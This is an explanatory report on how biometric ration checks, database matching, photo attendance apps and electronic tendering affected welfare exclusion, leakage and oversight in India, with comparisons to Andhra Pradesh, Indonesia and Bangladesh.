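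In the blocks still waiting for machines, the state sent goods worth Rs 579 per ration card per month in early 2017, and households received Rs 463 worth, so 20% leaked. Fake households accounted for little of this. The survey team found and interviewed 97% of the sampled households, confirmed that 1.5% did not exist, and could not determine the status of the rest. Most of the loss came from the 15% of households that received nothing in a given month. Households that received something got 94% of what they were due. Nearly all the households that never collected their grain wanted it.

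A fingerprint check stops people from collecting grain in someone else's name, which was a small part of the problem. It also could not save the state money by itself, because shipments did not yet depend on sales. As one would expect, leakage did not fall, and the average value that households received hardly changed. Collecting the grain cost households 17% more in time and money, and wasted trips to the shop doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month.

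A few households suffered serious losses that the averages don't show. The share of households that received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, or nearly 300,000 people in the areas the sample represented. That estimate is significant only at the 10% level, but the pattern is clearer among the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number before the reform. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points, an increase of about half. These households were poorer and less educated than the others. Shops with weak mobile signals did no worse than shops with strong ones, although many critics had expected them to. The main obstacle was a missing link between two databases, which a dealer could not repair and had no authority to work around.

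### When the state cut the shipments

Reconciliation began everywhere in July 2017, so there was no longer a comparison group without it. The researchers instead compared the months after July with the earlier trend, and compared rice and wheat with sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile. Supplies of rice and wheat fell abruptly, while supplies of the other goods roughly followed their earlier trend.

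The random order in which dealers received the machines still mattered, because the state held dealers responsible for all the unsold grain in their digital records. Dealers who received machines early had eleven months of records, and the others had two.

| Reconciliation of rice and wheat, 2017 | Machines from August 2016 | Machines from April–May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded stock per shop, end of June | 7,715 kg | 3,346 kg |
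| Fall in value sent to shops, July | 37% | 19% |
| Part of July's fall that households bore | 34% | 22% |
| Fall in value sent, average July–October | 17% | 9% |
| Part of the four-month fall that households bore | 49% | 34% |
| Rise in share of beneficiaries who received nothing | 13 points | 4.3 points |

Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.2 to 1.7 million more people received nothing in July. The range depends on when the seven districts outside the experiment received their machines. Including the 300,000 people who had already lost their rations under the fingerprint check, between 1.5 and 2 million people lost rations at some point.

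Some customers also confirmed with a fingerprint that they had received more grain than the dealer gave them. They had a reason to, since a shop that recorded lower sales would receive less grain the next month. The record proved that the right person had come to the shop, but not how much rice that person carried home.

Dealers and customers complained. Officials exempted many dealers, and by October the state was enforcing the policy only weakly. It suspended reconciliation in November 2017 and brought it back in August 2018.

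### Deleted ration cards

Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards. In March 2017 its chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, announced that every card without a linked Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April. In September the state listed cancelling "fake" cards among its achievements.

Muralidharan and colleagues found that officials deleted 144,161 ration cards in the ten study districts between October 2016 and May 2018. That was 6% of all cards, three times the share they had deleted in the previous two years. Officials deleted 36% of cards without a linked number, compared with 2% of linked cards. The researchers found that 88% of the deleted cards belonged to real households.

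The 88% is not an exact rate of wrongful exclusion, because a household can exist without being entitled to rations. The economists Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, who had done their own surveys in Jharkhand, addressed this in September 2020 on Ideas for India, an economics and policy website. They wrote that most rural households in the state are eligible and that the cancellations had little to do with eligibility. They also reported that officials had not told cardholders about the cancellations or given reasons, and that the state had never published the list of cancelled cards. Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl whose family's card was among those cancelled, died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

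The deletions also make one of the state's progress figures harder to interpret. The share of cards with a linked number rose from under 80% in May 2016 to more than 99% two years later. Much of the rise came from people linking their cards, but deleting an unlinked card also raises the share. An official who watched only that percentage would have seen steady improvement whether unlinked cards were being linked or deleted.

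### Whether the savings justified the losses

Nobody in the academic debate defended the fingerprint check on its own. Drèze, Khera, Somanchi and a colleague surveyed 890 households in June 2017 and concluded that the check had brought "pain without gain". Muralidharan and colleagues agreed with that verdict for the first phase, but argued that the check was mainly useful as preparation for reconciliation, which did reduce leakage.

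In their September 2020 article, Drèze and colleagues objected that this could hardly be called a reduction. Much of what the state saved in July was grain that it had sent in earlier months, so the saving was a one-off recovery of past leakage. The saving faded within three months, and the policy collapsed in the fourth. They also complained that newspaper articles and tweets about the study had given the impression that a randomised experiment had found less leakage, when the experiment had found no reduction. In their view, reconciliation needs complete sales records but not Aadhaar, and simple smartcards would probably provide those records more reliably.

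Muralidharan and colleagues replied in Ideas for India the following month. They accepted that they should have distinguished the experimental results from the others, but defended the result. Nobody had suggested another reason why only rice and wheat supplies should have dropped in July. The drop was larger where dealers had accumulated more recorded stock, and the experiment had determined which dealers those were. Dealers who received the machines early had also expected the bribe for a shop licence to fall by 72%, presumably because they expected to have less grain to steal.

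The two sides also emphasised different periods. Muralidharan and colleagues chose July because the state followed its own rules most closely that month. In July, lower leakage accounted for two thirds of the fall in supplies in areas that got the machines early. Drèze and colleagues chose the four-month average, under which households bore about half the fall. July is also a poor guide to lasting savings because the researchers measured leakage as the value of grain sent minus the value received, so unsold grain in a dealer's storeroom counted as leaked. When a dealer handed out that grain in July, measured leakage fell even if the dealer stole as much as before.

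Muralidharan and colleagues tried to remove this effect in a separate estimate. They used the random timing of the machines to measure how the damage varied with a shop's recorded stock, then projected the results for a shop that started with none. In that "clean slate" case, the value sent to shops would have fallen by Rs 59 per card, leakage would have fallen by 77%, and households would have lost nothing. Drèze and colleagues called the projection speculative. It does not extend far beyond the data, because 15% of shops had less than a tenth of a month's entitlement in stock. But it assumes that getting machines early changed the effect of reconciliation only through the recorded stock. That would be wrong if, for example, dealers with eleven months' practice had learned tricks that newer users had not. The estimate also relies on four months in which enforcement was breaking down.

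In their last reply, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) said their main concern had always been that the study had no evidence of a sustained fall in leakage, not that it lacked an experiment. They added that an adviser to the state might reasonably recommend further uses of the system if officials promised to treat people better, but an adviser to the cardholders would be wise to doubt that promise.

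There is strong evidence that shipments and leakage fell in July, but little evidence that the gain lasted. A household survey after August 2018, when reconciliation returned and nearly all cards had linked numbers, would have helped settle whether it did, but neither side had one. If the clean-slate estimate is right, Jharkhand could have had most of the savings without taking food from anyone, so the savings cannot justify the losses.

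### Andhra Pradesh kept a manual route

The same three researchers had earlier evaluated biometric payments in the state of Andhra Pradesh. The state government paid wages from a rural jobs programme, along with pensions, through village agents. It introduced "Smartcards" that let people confirm their identity by fingerprint without an internet connection. Leakage fell, and the payments became easier to collect. In the researchers' survey, 93% of respondents viewed the Smartcards favourably, compared with 44% for the Jharkhand reform.

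Andhra Pradesh introduced the cards over several years and let agents pay people who had no card or whose fingerprints did not match. After two years, fewer than half of the payments went through a fingerprint check. In Jharkhand, more than 90% of households said their shop was using the check within six months.

Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference to the governments' aims. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve payments for recipients and passed on its savings, while Jharkhand wanted to spend less. Drèze and colleagues give more weight to technology, since a card that works offline has fewer ways to fail. The Jharkhand results give this explanation little support, because shops with online machines did no worse than shops with offline ones. The two programmes also differed in what they delivered, cash in Andhra Pradesh and grain in Jharkhand, and in how quickly the governments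 introduced them, so comparing the two states cannot isolate the effect of the manual route.

The better evidence for a manual override comes from within Jharkhand. The harm from the fingerprint check was concentrated in households without a linked number, and dealers could have prevented much of it if they had been allowed to serve those households from the old ration card. This would have allowed little fraud at that stage, since at most 3% of cards belonged to invented households and the state was still sending every shop its full supply. Andhra Pradesh cut leakage while about half of its payments were still manual, so a system with a manual override can still reduce leakage.

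Overrides become riskier once shipments depend on recorded sales, because a dealer could record a manual sale to someone who never came and keep the grain, as dealers did with paper ledgers. Officials could limit this by logging each override, looking for shops that use it unusually often, and phoning some of the customers. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend regular calls to beneficiaries for the broader purpose of finding out quickly when people are losing out.

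### What officials could see and correct

Jharkhand's officials knew far more about the shops after the reform. The online machines reported each sale immediately, and the others had to upload theirs within 48 hours. For the first time, the state could estimate how much unsold grain each dealer should have. This improved the state's capacity for oversight without the loss of any expert staff, because there had never been reliable sales records for anyone to examine.

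The new records were much less useful for finding hungry people. If a household had no sale in a given month, the family might have moved away for work, failed the fingerprint check, or found the shop without grain, and someone would have had to ask them to find out which. Drèze and colleagues also reported that some dealers told customers the check had failed when it had not. Complaint channels existed, but few people used them and most thought them ineffective.

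Officials often cited the fall in spending after reconciliation as proof that they had stopped theft, although part of the saving was food that legitimate customers no longer received. In Andhra Pradesh, official spending did not change, so anyone who looked only at the accounts would have concluded that the reform had achieved nothing. Researchers found out what had happened in each state by comparing the accounts with household surveys.

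The power to correct mistakes was badly distributed. In Andhra Pradesh, an agent could pay someone on the spot, whereas in Jharkhand, a dealer could recognize a widow as a regular customer but had no permission to override the machine. Staff at block and district offices could link her card, but this required another trip and did not help her that month. Only the state government could change the reconciliation formula, and it took four months to suspend the formula. Dealers who pressed for exemptions got relief sooner than many of their customers. A household could still collect the previous month's grain, but older rations lapsed, so a family that the system turned away for several months lost most of that food.

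### The agency behind the match

When a fingerprint check failed, Jharkhand could not find out why. The central database belonged to UIDAI. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined UIDAI's work in *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021), which covered 2014–15 to 2018–19, with some figures up to March 2021.

CAG found that UIDAI had no system for analysing failed checks. UIDAI said that requests arrived without location data, so it could not calculate failure rates by state and had not investigated the causes. The finance ministry had published estimates for 2016–17 that put the failure rate at 49% in Jharkhand, 37% in Rajasthan and 5% in one district of Andhra Pradesh. UIDAI told the auditors that the national success rate of fingerprint checks had risen from 70–72% in 2016–17 to 74–76% in 2019–20, but gave no evidence. These figures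 count attempts, and a person who fails once may succeed on the second or third try, so a state could have a very high failure rate while only a few per cent of its households lost their grain altogether.

Oversight of a fingerprint check was therefore split among parties that each had only part of the information. The dealer could see the customer but not the stored fingerprint, and the state could see a missing sale but not the reason for it. UIDAI knew that a print had not matched, but not where the person was or whether they had gone home without food. Explaining an error would have required combining what all three knew, and CAG found no arrangement for doing so.

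Some failures began at enrolment. If a scanner failed four times to get a good fingerprint, the operator could use "forced capture" to store a poor one. UIDAI allowed this so that as many people as possible could enrol. People with bad prints could later have them retaken. In 2018–19 UIDAI completed 30.4 million biometric updates, 73% of which were voluntary updates that residents had to pay for. CAG regarded this as a sign of poor original data and objected to charging people for a problem that UIDAI could not diagnose. Some of those updates must have had other causes, since fingerprints change with age and manual work.

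The database had other faults. By November 2019 UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 numbers as duplicates. This was fewer than one in 2,000 of the numbers issued, but CAG found that UIDAI had discovered some duplicates only because residents reported them. At the Bengaluru office, auditors also saw different people's numbers linked to the same biometric data. UIDAI did not know how many numbers issued before July 2016 lacked the required identity documents.

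HCL Infosystems ran UIDAI's technology under a contract worth Rs 19.8 billion and chose the three companies that supplied the matching software. The contract set targets for how often the system accepted the wrong person or rejected the right one, and the suppliers regularly missed them. UIDAI's technical centre recommended penalties of Rs 133 million for the period up to January 2019, but UIDAI imposed none.

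The reason was the wording of the contract. It capped total penalties at 20% of each quarterly payment, and HCL's other failures had already used up the whole 20%. The quarterly payment also excluded the money for the matching software, so penalties could never reduce that money. HCL could in principle fine its suppliers, but in November 2016 HCL and the suppliers changed their agreement, with UIDAI's consent, so that HCL would waive the suppliers' penalties whenever UIDAI waived HCL's. As a result, nobody paid anything for missing the error targets. UIDAI had people who could measure the errors, but it had agreed to terms that left it unable to act on their findings.

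CAG was equally critical of UIDAI's staffing. In March 2021 UIDAI had filled 243 of its 349 posts, mostly with officials on loan from other departments. It hired its technical support staff through the National Institute for Smart Governance, a non-profit company with a majority of private shareholders, and had used about Rs 2 billion of the company's services by March 2020. UIDAI advertised for permanent staff in January 2020 but had appointed none by March 2021. The auditors concluded that it had relied on outsiders instead of building its own expertise. UIDAI had used outside experts from the start and still did a decade later, so automation did not cause it to lose its experts.

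CAG itself had incomplete information, because UIDAI delayed or withheld several kinds of records, including details of authentication checks and customers' complaints. Auditors would need these to trace a failed fingerprint check to a person who went without food. UIDAI's headquarters also missed complaints that people made at regional offices.

### Changes after the audit

UIDAI agreed to the auditors' recommendations in October 2020. By then it had bypassed HCL and signed contracts directly with three new suppliers of matching software, with penalties for missing the error targets. Whether UIDAI will enforce the penalties depends partly on having its own staff to measure the errors and argue with the suppliers. Parliament did not receive the report until April 2022 (auditors' press release, *Audit Report on ‘Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India’ Presented*, 2022), nearly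 five years after Jharkhand had cut its shipments.

In November 2020 Drèze and colleagues wrote that the central government was already asking states across India to link every ration card to Aadhaar, using the same kind of ultimatum as in Jharkhand. The government also wanted people to be able to buy their rations at any shop in the country. Muralidharan and colleagues liked this idea because customers who can go elsewhere are harder to cheat and migrant workers could collect rations where they work. Drèze and colleagues feared that the complicated change would repeat Jharkhand's chaos on a larger scale. The estimate was still 1.5 to 2 million people when Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) published the study in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*.

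UIDAI responded to failing fingerprints by adding other checks. It encouraged shops and agencies to buy iris scanners, which cost more than fingerprint readers, and in October 2020 it was testing a face recognition system. A face check could help manual workers whose fingerprints have worn away, but not households whose cards have no linked number, the group that lost most in Jharkhand. CAG noted that nobody had yet tested the alternatives on a large scale. Unless UIDAI also starts to record who fails and why, it will not be able to tell whether face checks work for the people whose fingerprints failed.

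## India: welfare record matching and photo attendance checks

The machines in Jharkhand's ration shops checked the identity of people collecting grain. Telangana, a state in southern India, used software earlier in the process, to help decide which families could have a ration card. Officials there had traditionally visited welfare applicants and examined their documents before approving them. In 2016 the state gave these officials Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from several government databases into a profile of each resident. The profile helps show whether a family is too well off for aid.

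According to the Pulitzer Center, a US organisation that funds journalism, officials still had to check applicants in person, but they had to look up the system's answer before deciding. They could accept that answer or give reasons and evidence for going against it. Disagreeing therefore took more work than agreeing, and an official who approved a family that the system had rejected probably also risked more blame.

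### How a stranger's car joins a poor family's record

When two databases share no reliable ID number, entity resolution software compares names, dates of birth and addresses to infer whether two records describe the same person. Telangana uses software of this kind from a private company, Posidex Technologies.

In a hypothetical case, a farm labourer's ration card lists him as K. Ramesh, born in 1970. The vehicle register lists a car owner called Kandula Ramesh, born in the same year, who lives in another village in the same district. The labourer's K stands for a different family name. The matching software gives up to 50 points for a similar name, 30 for the year of birth and 20 for the address, and links any two records that score at least 75. These two score 80, with 45 points for the names because the initial fits, 30 for the year and 5 for the shared district. The labourer therefore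 appears to own a car, and he loses his ration card under a rule that excludes families with cars.

Raising the threshold to 85 would save Ramesh. But it would also miss some real car owners whose names a clerk had misspelled.

Even a small rate of false links can do a lot of damage when most families are poor. Suppose the software checks a million households, of which 20,000 own a car. It finds 18,000 of these owners but also links a stranger's car to 1% of the other 980,000 households, or 9,800. It has classified 98.8% of households correctly, but 35% of the families it flagged have no car.

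An official who sees only the words "owns a car" has no reason to doubt them. The registration number and the owner's full name would let the official trace the mistake. Visiting the house and seeing no car would at least raise suspicion, although the family could still own one.

### 1.9 million cancelled cards

In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) heard a challenge to Telangana, which had cancelled 1.9 million ration cards without giving the cardholders a hearing. The state's High Court had dismissed the case on the ground that the lockdown was over. The Supreme Court ordered the state to carry out field checks on all the cancelled cards. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022), a court report named after a judge's remark, describes the judges telling the state that this was "not a luxury litigation".

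Press counts of the cancelled cards differ. The Deccan Herald put the number at 2.1 million and reported that the state had used 17 parameters to select them, after a 2016 central government directive. The judges also asked the state's most senior civil servant to explain how the cards had been cancelled. It is unclear how many cancellations depended on a match between databases, since some cards may have been cancelled for other reasons, such as a family holding two.

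The order required a great deal of work. In a fact-check of a viral post, Parasa cites a 2022 newspaper report that listed 95,040 deleted cards in Medchal district alone. One official visiting 20 homes a day would need about 4,750 working days to cover that district and about 95,000 to cover the whole state. Before cancelling any cards, the state could have visited 400 randomly chosen households and estimated the share of cancellations that would be wrong to within about five percentage points.

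The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, followed several women who went to the High Court after losing their rations. In November 2023 the court found two of them eligible, but they still had to wait for the state to issue new cards. The Collective found that thousands of poor people had wrongly lost subsidised food. That number is small next to 1.9 million, which could mean that most cancellations were justified or that officials had properly checked only a fraction of the families. Telling which is true would require knowing how many homes officials visited, how many of those families they found eligible, and how many got their cards back.

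### Who could explain a match

Outsiders could not find out how the software linked records. Amnesty International (2024) tried to audit it but had to stop because it had difficulty getting access. Posidex did not answer the journalists' questions, and according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it had not replied to Amnesty's letter when Amnesty published its findings. Telangana, as Posidex's client, may still have been able to get an explanation. But a family that wants to contest a match also needs to know which records the system joined. Amnesty International argues that buying such systems from private companies makes them harder to investigate and leaves people with little access to a remedy.

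The Reporters' Collective also concluded that the state knew about the mistakes and did not fix them. If so, the state's oversight failed mainly at correcting mistakes.

South First reported in *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) that the state was using the same technology for new ration card applications. It also reported that rights organisations later asked Telangana to audit Samagra Vedika, publish how it works, guarantee human review, carry out the Supreme Court's order and restore the families the state had wrongly excluded. The central Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution told Parliament that states are responsible for identifying ineligible cardholders, and that it had advised them to verify cases properly, including in the field.

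Haryana, in the north, has had the same problem as Telangana. It built a database of families, the Parivar Pehchan Patra, and used it with algorithms to identify genuine welfare recipients. The system listed thousands of living people as dead, and they lost their pensions. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) discusses the Telangana and Haryana systems together. A home visit could have corrected Haryana's error quickly, and more easily than a false car match, because the visitor would have seen that the pensioner was alive.

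### Two photographs a day

India's rural employment guarantee gives poor households paid manual work on local projects such as water works. Under the Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act (MGNREGA) of 2005, each rural household could ask for 100 days of work a year. Worksite supervisors, known as mates, record attendance on lists called muster rolls, which determine who gets paid. Officials away from the worksite cannot tell from a muster roll whether the people listed turned up, so a dishonest supervisor can add names and share the wages.

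The Ministry of Rural Development introduced a phone app in 2021, the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS), to make this harder. Mates had to photograph the workers twice a day, and the app stamped each picture with the time and location. The ministry told Parliament that, to ensure transparency and accountability, it required the app from January 2023 on all works except those that benefit an individual household.

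In principle, the app made it easier to check attendance from a distance, but it also gave mates more to do. Most mates are rural women with limited digital skills, according to the workers' group NREGA Sangharsh Morcha (reported in Counterview, 2025). They had to own a smartphone, pay for internet access and upload pictures from places with poor connections. Rebelo describes the arrangement as "two selfies a day or no pay". A mate could therefore see a woman work all day and still fail to get her attendance recorded. The app was meant to prevent leakage, but it also created a risk of wrongful exclusion.

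### The ministry puts people back

On 8 July 2025 the ministry admitted widespread misuse in a circular to the states. According to The Wire, the circular described photographs of other photographs, irrelevant images, attendance figures that did not match, and afternoon sessions without any picture. Summaries for civil-service exam candidates add that some pictures showed the wrong number of men and women, and that supervisors had uploaded duplicates.

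None of these tricks required technical skill, and most would be obvious to anyone who opened the picture. They worked because the app accepted an upload as proof of attendance and too few people looked at the images.

The ministry kept the app but added people to check its data. Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* reports that the ministry told states to set up monitoring cells at state, district and block level to review the daily attendance data and flag anomalies by hand. IAS Score's *Manipulation in MGNREGS Digital Attendance System* (2025) describes four levels of checks, starting with the village council.

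States had to staff the cells from existing employees, so the hours came out of other duties. A block with 200 worksites, each sending two pictures a day, would have 400 pictures to check. If a checker needs two minutes to count the people in a picture and compare them with the muster roll, a full check would take more than 13 hours a day, or nearly two full-time jobs. Bainbridge also thought people do this kind of monitoring badly, because most pictures will be fine and the checker's attention will drift.

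Critics thought the ministry had drawn the wrong lesson, and NREGA Sangharsh Morcha demanded that it scrap the app, which the group said had failed while placing unreasonable demands on mates. The ministry could reply that it had discovered the fraud in the app's photographs. Both points have some merit. Paper muster rolls were easy to falsify and gave a distant official much less to check.

### A new law and a role for AI

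In December 2025 India's Parliament replaced MGNREGA with *The Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (2025), usually shortened to VB-G RAM G. The new law came into force on 1 July 2026 and raised the employment guarantee to 125 days.

Its preamble includes the "use of Artificial Intelligence for planning, audits and fraud-risk mitigation". Section 24, which governs technology and transparency, does not mention AI. It requires biometric authentication of workers, officials and transactions, in the manner the central government specifies. It also provides for satellite imagery and digital maps of the works, monitoring by mobile app, and weekly publication of muster rolls and payments.

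The law keeps several human checks. District officials must inspect works periodically, and a local official must settle each complaint within seven days. Village assemblies must conduct social audits, in which residents compare the official records with what they know happened. Village councils must give the assemblies the muster rolls, bills and geotagged photographs. These audits could be a strong form of oversight, because residents know who worked on a project and whether it was built.

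However, the central government specifies the technology, while state governments have to provide the staff and pay compensation when wages arrive late. A fault in a central app could therefore cost a state money even though the state has no authority to fix it.

The government presents the technology as an aid to officials. Vikaspedia, a government information portal, describes AI and biometrics as a way to identify irregularities early. Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026) reported in July that AI would flag potential irregularities and analyse trends but would not approve or reject projects automatically. Telangana's officials also formally had the final say, so a lot will depend on whether officials can dismiss a flag as easily as they can act on it.

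### Empty worksites in Jaisalmer

A large fraud came to light within two months. On 21 August 2026 the ministry and the government of Rajasthan, a state in western India, discussed some 256,000 cases in which attendance records reused a worker's photograph. About 205,000 of them came from one district, Jaisalmer, according to webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026; a lakh is 100,000).

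One village council, Pochhina, accounted for 59,715. If they all dated from after 1 July, that would be more than 1,000 a day. Anyone who had sorted the data by village would have seen how many came from Pochhina.

The state sent a team from its capital, Jaipur, to visit the villages with local officials and experts. In most areas they found no workers and no sign of work, although the system had recorded attendance and wages had gone to bank accounts. Hemant Swaroop Mathur, the commissioner who led the team, said officials suspected a clone of the official app, which apparently let people submit old pictures and mark attendance from outside the 50-metre zone around the worksite. Some entries had no photograph. The investigation was still under way, and officials had already rejected many of the records.

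Comparing images across thousands of records revealed the duplicates. This presumably took software, since a person looking at one picture cannot know that it also appeared the week before. A government audit of the app found the technical flaws. But only the visits showed that no work had been done, because a lazy supervisor with a real crew could also have submitted duplicate pictures. It is unclear whether staff in Jaisalmer failed to follow the ministry's 2025 instructions on manual checks, or followed them and missed the fraud.

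The ministry responded with a more secure version of the app, developed with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and the rural development minister launched it in October (Odisha Diary's *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026)). According to Jagran's Hindi report *अब नहीं मारी जाएगी असली मजदूरों की हक की कमाई* (2026), the new version verifies faces with AI and can record attendance offline, which should help mates in places without a signal.

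On 4 November the opposition Congress party said a cloned app had produced fake attendance in Sant Kabir Nagar, a district of Uttar Pradesh, after a similar case in Gorakhpur (The Avenue Mail, *Congress slams BJP over MGNREGA attendance scam*, 2026). The accusation comes from a political rival and does not specify whether the fraud happened before or after the new version appeared. Face verification alone cannot stop a cloned app if the ministry's servers still accept what the clone sends.

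### Visits before and after a decision

Officials in Telangana already visited applicants, and Samagra Vedika did not formally end these visits. The state did, however, start showing officials the software's answer before they judged the family, and required them to justify any disagreement. Officials may defer to the software because of automation bias, but the extra paperwork could also lead officials who fully trust their own judgement to defer. If officials instead visited first and recorded their conclusions before seeing the software's answer, each conclusion would be an independent check on the other.

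The attendance app collected the evidence on which the government based wage payments, but it did not judge who was entitled to them. Three years after making the app mandatory, the ministry had to find people to examine that evidence.

The errors also affected different people. A family that loses its ration card knows it and may complain, even if the complaint takes years to reach a judge. Hardly anyone complains about wages paid for work that was never done, because the recipients have no reason to. Field visits are therefore most needed to detect leakage, while a working appeals process can reveal some wrongful exclusions.

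Who makes the visit matters too. Under the 2025 instructions, the village council was the first to check attendance, but it is close to the people who record attendance and may include some of those responsible for the fraud. By contrast, the leader of the Jaisalmer team came from the state capital.

Neither case provides good evidence of hollowing out. The Supreme Court assumed in 2022 that Telangana still had people who could visit 1.9 million households, and the ministry assumed in 2025 that states could find checkers among their existing staff. Staffing records could show whether they were right. If Telangana had fewer field officials in 2022 than in 2016 because Samagra Vedika was supposed to do their work, that would count as hollowing out.

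## Electronic tendering platforms in Asia, Mexico and Albania

India's attendance app gave distant officials photographs to inspect, although few of them looked. Electronic tendering gives governments similar records of their purchases. When a ministry needs a road or a supply of medicines, it usually invites firms to compete for the contract. Officials used to run these competitions on paper, but many governments now use a website that stores the notices, bids and results. Software usually handles the paperwork, while officials still judge the bids.

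### From notice to award

In the early 2000s, an Indian firm that wanted to build a rural road had to visit the state roads department several times. The department advertised the contract in newspapers and handed out the bidding documents, and firms brought back sealed bids. Engineers decided which firms had the training, equipment and experience needed, and the lowest bidder among them won.

Much could go wrong on the way, as Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues describe in *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (2014). Contractors said that people had threatened them or barred them from handing in bids. There were also claims that officials altered bids, read them early or lost them on purpose. A platform changes some of these steps and leaves others alone:

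| Step | On paper | On a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Officials advertise in newspapers | Anyone can read the notice online |
| Documents | Firms collect them from an official, who can withhold them | Firms download them |
| Bid | Firms deliver an envelope, which officials can lose or open early | Firms upload a file, and the software records the time |
| Technical review | Engineers judge whether each firm can do the job | Engineers still judge |
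| Price | Officials compare the remaining bids | Software can rank them |
| Building work | Inspectors visit the site | Inspectors still visit |

The platform takes over clerical work and can reject late bids, refuse forms with empty fields and keep prices locked until the opening. But it also removes the counter where a clerk might notice one man handing in bids for three supposedly rival firms. Software can look for similar signs, such as three bids from the same computer, but only if somebody programs the check. A platform that checks only whether a firm has attached a certificate of experience does not read the certificate, just as the benefits software in Brazil did not read the files it asked for.

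Officials can help a favoured firm most during the technical review. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues examined 190 road contracts that the state of Uttar Pradesh tendered on paper between 2001 and 2006. In 95% of them, officials considered only one firm's price, because nobody else had bid or because they had disqualified everyone else. Whenever they disqualified anyone on technical grounds, exactly one bidder was left. Officials can do the same on an electronic platform, but the platform can record who did it and how often.

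### Better roads at the same price

India and Indonesia both introduced electronic tendering one region at a time, so Lewis-Faupel and colleagues could compare regions that had it with regions that did not yet. In India, nine of 27 states and territories adopted it for a national rural roads programme between 2004 and August 2009. Indonesia's public works ministry started in Jakarta in 2004 and extended the system to its 33 provincial offices over the next five years, moving roughly outwards from the capital. Indonesian firms could register, download documents, submit their qualifications and post complaints online, but regulations still required them to deliver the final bid by hand.

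The researchers measured how much outcomes changed in a region after it adopted the platform, and subtracted the change over the same period in regions still using paper. For example, if the share of a state's roads that passed inspection rose from 70% to 85% after it adopted the platform, while the share in other states rose from 70% to 73%, the platform's estimated effect would be 12 points. That is the 15-point rise minus the 3 points that would probably have happened anyway. The data covered more than 20,000 contracts in India and 14,000 tenders in Indonesia.

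| Outcome | Indian roads | Indonesian construction | Indonesian consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract price | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Contracts finished late | No detectable change from 78% | Down 16 points from 96% | No detectable change |
| Finished roads rated satisfactory at first inspection | Up 12 points from 83% | No data | No data |
| Winner from the same district (India) or province (Indonesia) | Down 11 points from 58% | No detectable change | Down 23 points from 65% |

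The two Indonesian changes are significant only at the 10% level. The price estimate is more precise for India, where the data rule out a fall of more than about 3%, than for Indonesian construction, where a fall of up to 14% remains possible. The gain in road quality comes from 1,783 finished roads, and the researchers found no clear improvement when they included roads still under construction. The regions also did not adopt the system at random. Andhra Pradesh, the first Indian state to adopt it, was already a technological leader. However, Lewis-Faupel and colleagues found no sign that the timing of adoption was related to changes in spending or to early trends in contract prices.

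Prices stayed the same after the change, but different firms won. This suggests that corrupt officials had not been choosing the most efficient firms and taking a cut, because a cleaner system would then have lowered prices without changing who won. Between half and four fifths of the improvement in Indian roads came from contracts going to better contractors. In Indonesia, about a third of the fall in late projects came from a change in who won, and the rest came from existing contractors becoming more punctual. The average number of bids did not rise in either country, so the platform seems to have helped by changing which firms took part rather than how many.

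It is less clear why better firms got in. Outsiders may have found it easier to learn about contracts, or local rivals may have found it harder to keep outsiders away. The study cannot separate these explanations. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues published the final version in 2016 with the same main conclusions.

Publishing tender results cannot explain Indonesia's gains, because the ministry was already posting every firm's bid and the winner's name online after paper tenders, before provinces adopted the platform. The Indian website published only final contracts, so the researchers had to collect data on individual bids by hand, which they managed to do for four states. An auditor looking for engineers who always disqualified every bidder but one would have had the same difficulty.

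The study also did not measure what officials knew. They may have become better at judging bids, or they may have forgotten how to run a tender without the website, and the price and quality figures would not show which. The evaluation relied heavily on expertise outside the platform, because the quality ratings came from retired engineers whom the national roads programme sent to inspect randomly chosen roads outside their own states. Without their ratings, the Indian data would have shown no change in price or delays, and the reform would have looked like a failure. A roads department that stopped hiring young engineers because a website ran its tenders would eventually run short of engineers who could do these inspections.

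### Who wins in Bangladesh

Bangladesh launched a national platform, e-GP, in 2011. Under the earlier paper system, politically connected firms physically blocked others from taking part, and intimidation and violence scared off newcomers, according to *Digital Bangladesh Impact of electronic government procurement*, from the IGC, a research centre based at the London School of Economics and Oxford. Firms that bid online do not have to submit tenders in person, where others could block them. But the platform cannot stop firms from agreeing beforehand who will win, or a powerful contractor from pressuring a rival by phone.

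Transparency International Bangladesh, the national branch of an anti-corruption organisation, has analysed the platform's records twice. Its 2023 study found that one contract in five had attracted a single bid. These contracts were worth about Tk 600 billion over 11 years, or 15% of the value of all contracts on the platform (The Daily Star's *Tk 60,000cr contracts awarded in 11 years based on single bids*). Under the open tendering method, which ought to attract the most competition, 65% of contracts drew fewer than four bidders (Transparency International Bangladesh's *e-Procurement in Bangladesh*).

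A single bid can have innocent causes, such as a remote site or a specialised machine, and single bids are also common in richer countries. Scan TV's *Procurement with AI, the government launches the project for the new system* quotes Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, as putting the European Union average at 32.3% of contracts. By that measure, Bangladesh's one in five is not remarkable. The clustering of its single bids is more suspicious. At 92 buying offices, three quarters of the tenders drew only one bid, and 416 contractors faced no competitor in at least three quarters of the tenders in question. An auditor could start with those offices and contractors.

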